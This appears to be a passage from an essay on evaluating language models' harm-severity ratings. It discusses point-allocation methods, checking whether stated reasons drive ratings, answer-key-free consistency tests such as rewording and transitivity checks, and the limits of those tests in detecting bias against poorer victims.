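Kilov and colleagues came closer by asking models to divide 100 points among the features they had identified. But the points show only each feature's relative importance, so someone might give all 100 to the loss of property whether a thief takes a pen or a house. Designers would still need to know how severe the harm was overall and whose division of the points was correct.

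Reasons are more useful for showing when a model has answered the wrong question. If a model rates the harm of the nurse's fatal injection low because she couldn't have known, it is judging her blame instead of the harm. We can mark that explanation as a mistake without deciding whether the patient's death should be rated 95 or 100.

However, the explanation may not give the actual cause of the rating. If a model's explanation for rating the messages 80 is that the man had read them for a year, designers can change the year to a single day and ask again in a fresh conversation. If the rating is still 80, the length of time probably wasn't the cause.

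### Errors that show without an answer key

Consistency tests can sometimes reveal a mistake even when nobody knows the right rating. Suppose a model rates a harm 30, then 70 when we reword the story without changing its meaning. If the harm has one correct severity, the two errors must add up to at least 40, so the average error is at least 20. In general, if the ratings are *a* and *b*, the average error is at least

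|*a* − *b*| / 2

This also works if every rating within a range *w* points wide is correct. If we measure error as the distance to the nearest correct rating, the average error is at least (|*a* − *b*| − *w*)/2. With a range 30 points wide, ratings of 30 and 70 imply an average error of at least 5, wherever the range lies.

But a model that answers 55 to everything passes this test, so designers also need to test changes that should alter the rating. The 2025 rewording experiment did this, and models' ratings barely changed when "shame" became "shave". A model also shouldn't rate the humiliation of having a diary read aloud as less severe when more colleagues hear it, or a longer period of torture as less bad than a shorter one. Such tests require a moral judgement about the direction of the change, but hardly anyone would dispute the judgements in these examples.

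A model's rankings can also be checked for consistency. If its comparisons form a circle, as the three raters' majority verdicts did, at least one comparison is wrong, though the circle doesn't show which. This assumes that "worse than" is always transitive, which a few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, doubt.

This test requires asking the model to compare cases in pairs, because any three slider ratings automatically form a consistent order. The three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular (for example, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A), so a model choosing at random would contradict itself on only 25% of triples. A model that contradicts itself on 10% of triples is therefore only 15 percentage points better than chance.

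If models may answer "neither is worse", designers shouldn't require that answer to be transitive. In the small-improvement argument, one diary reading is worse than the other, but neither is worse or less bad than the theft. Designers who penalise this pattern would be assuming that every pair of harms has an exact ranking.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* proposes measuring a model's moral competence before anyone chooses which values it should have, using structural conditions instead of a human baseline. This avoids treating popular opinion as correct, but a model can meet these conditions and still be badly wrong. If it rated every harm to a poor person 30 points lower than the same harm to a rich person, its rankings could still be transitive and its answers stable under rewording.

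Designers could detect that prejudice by changing only the victim's income and checking that the rating stays the same. That test would work well if the harm were a broken leg in a country with free hospitals. If the harm were the theft of a month's wages, a model should probably rate it higher for a poor victim, so designers have to decide case by case when income matters.
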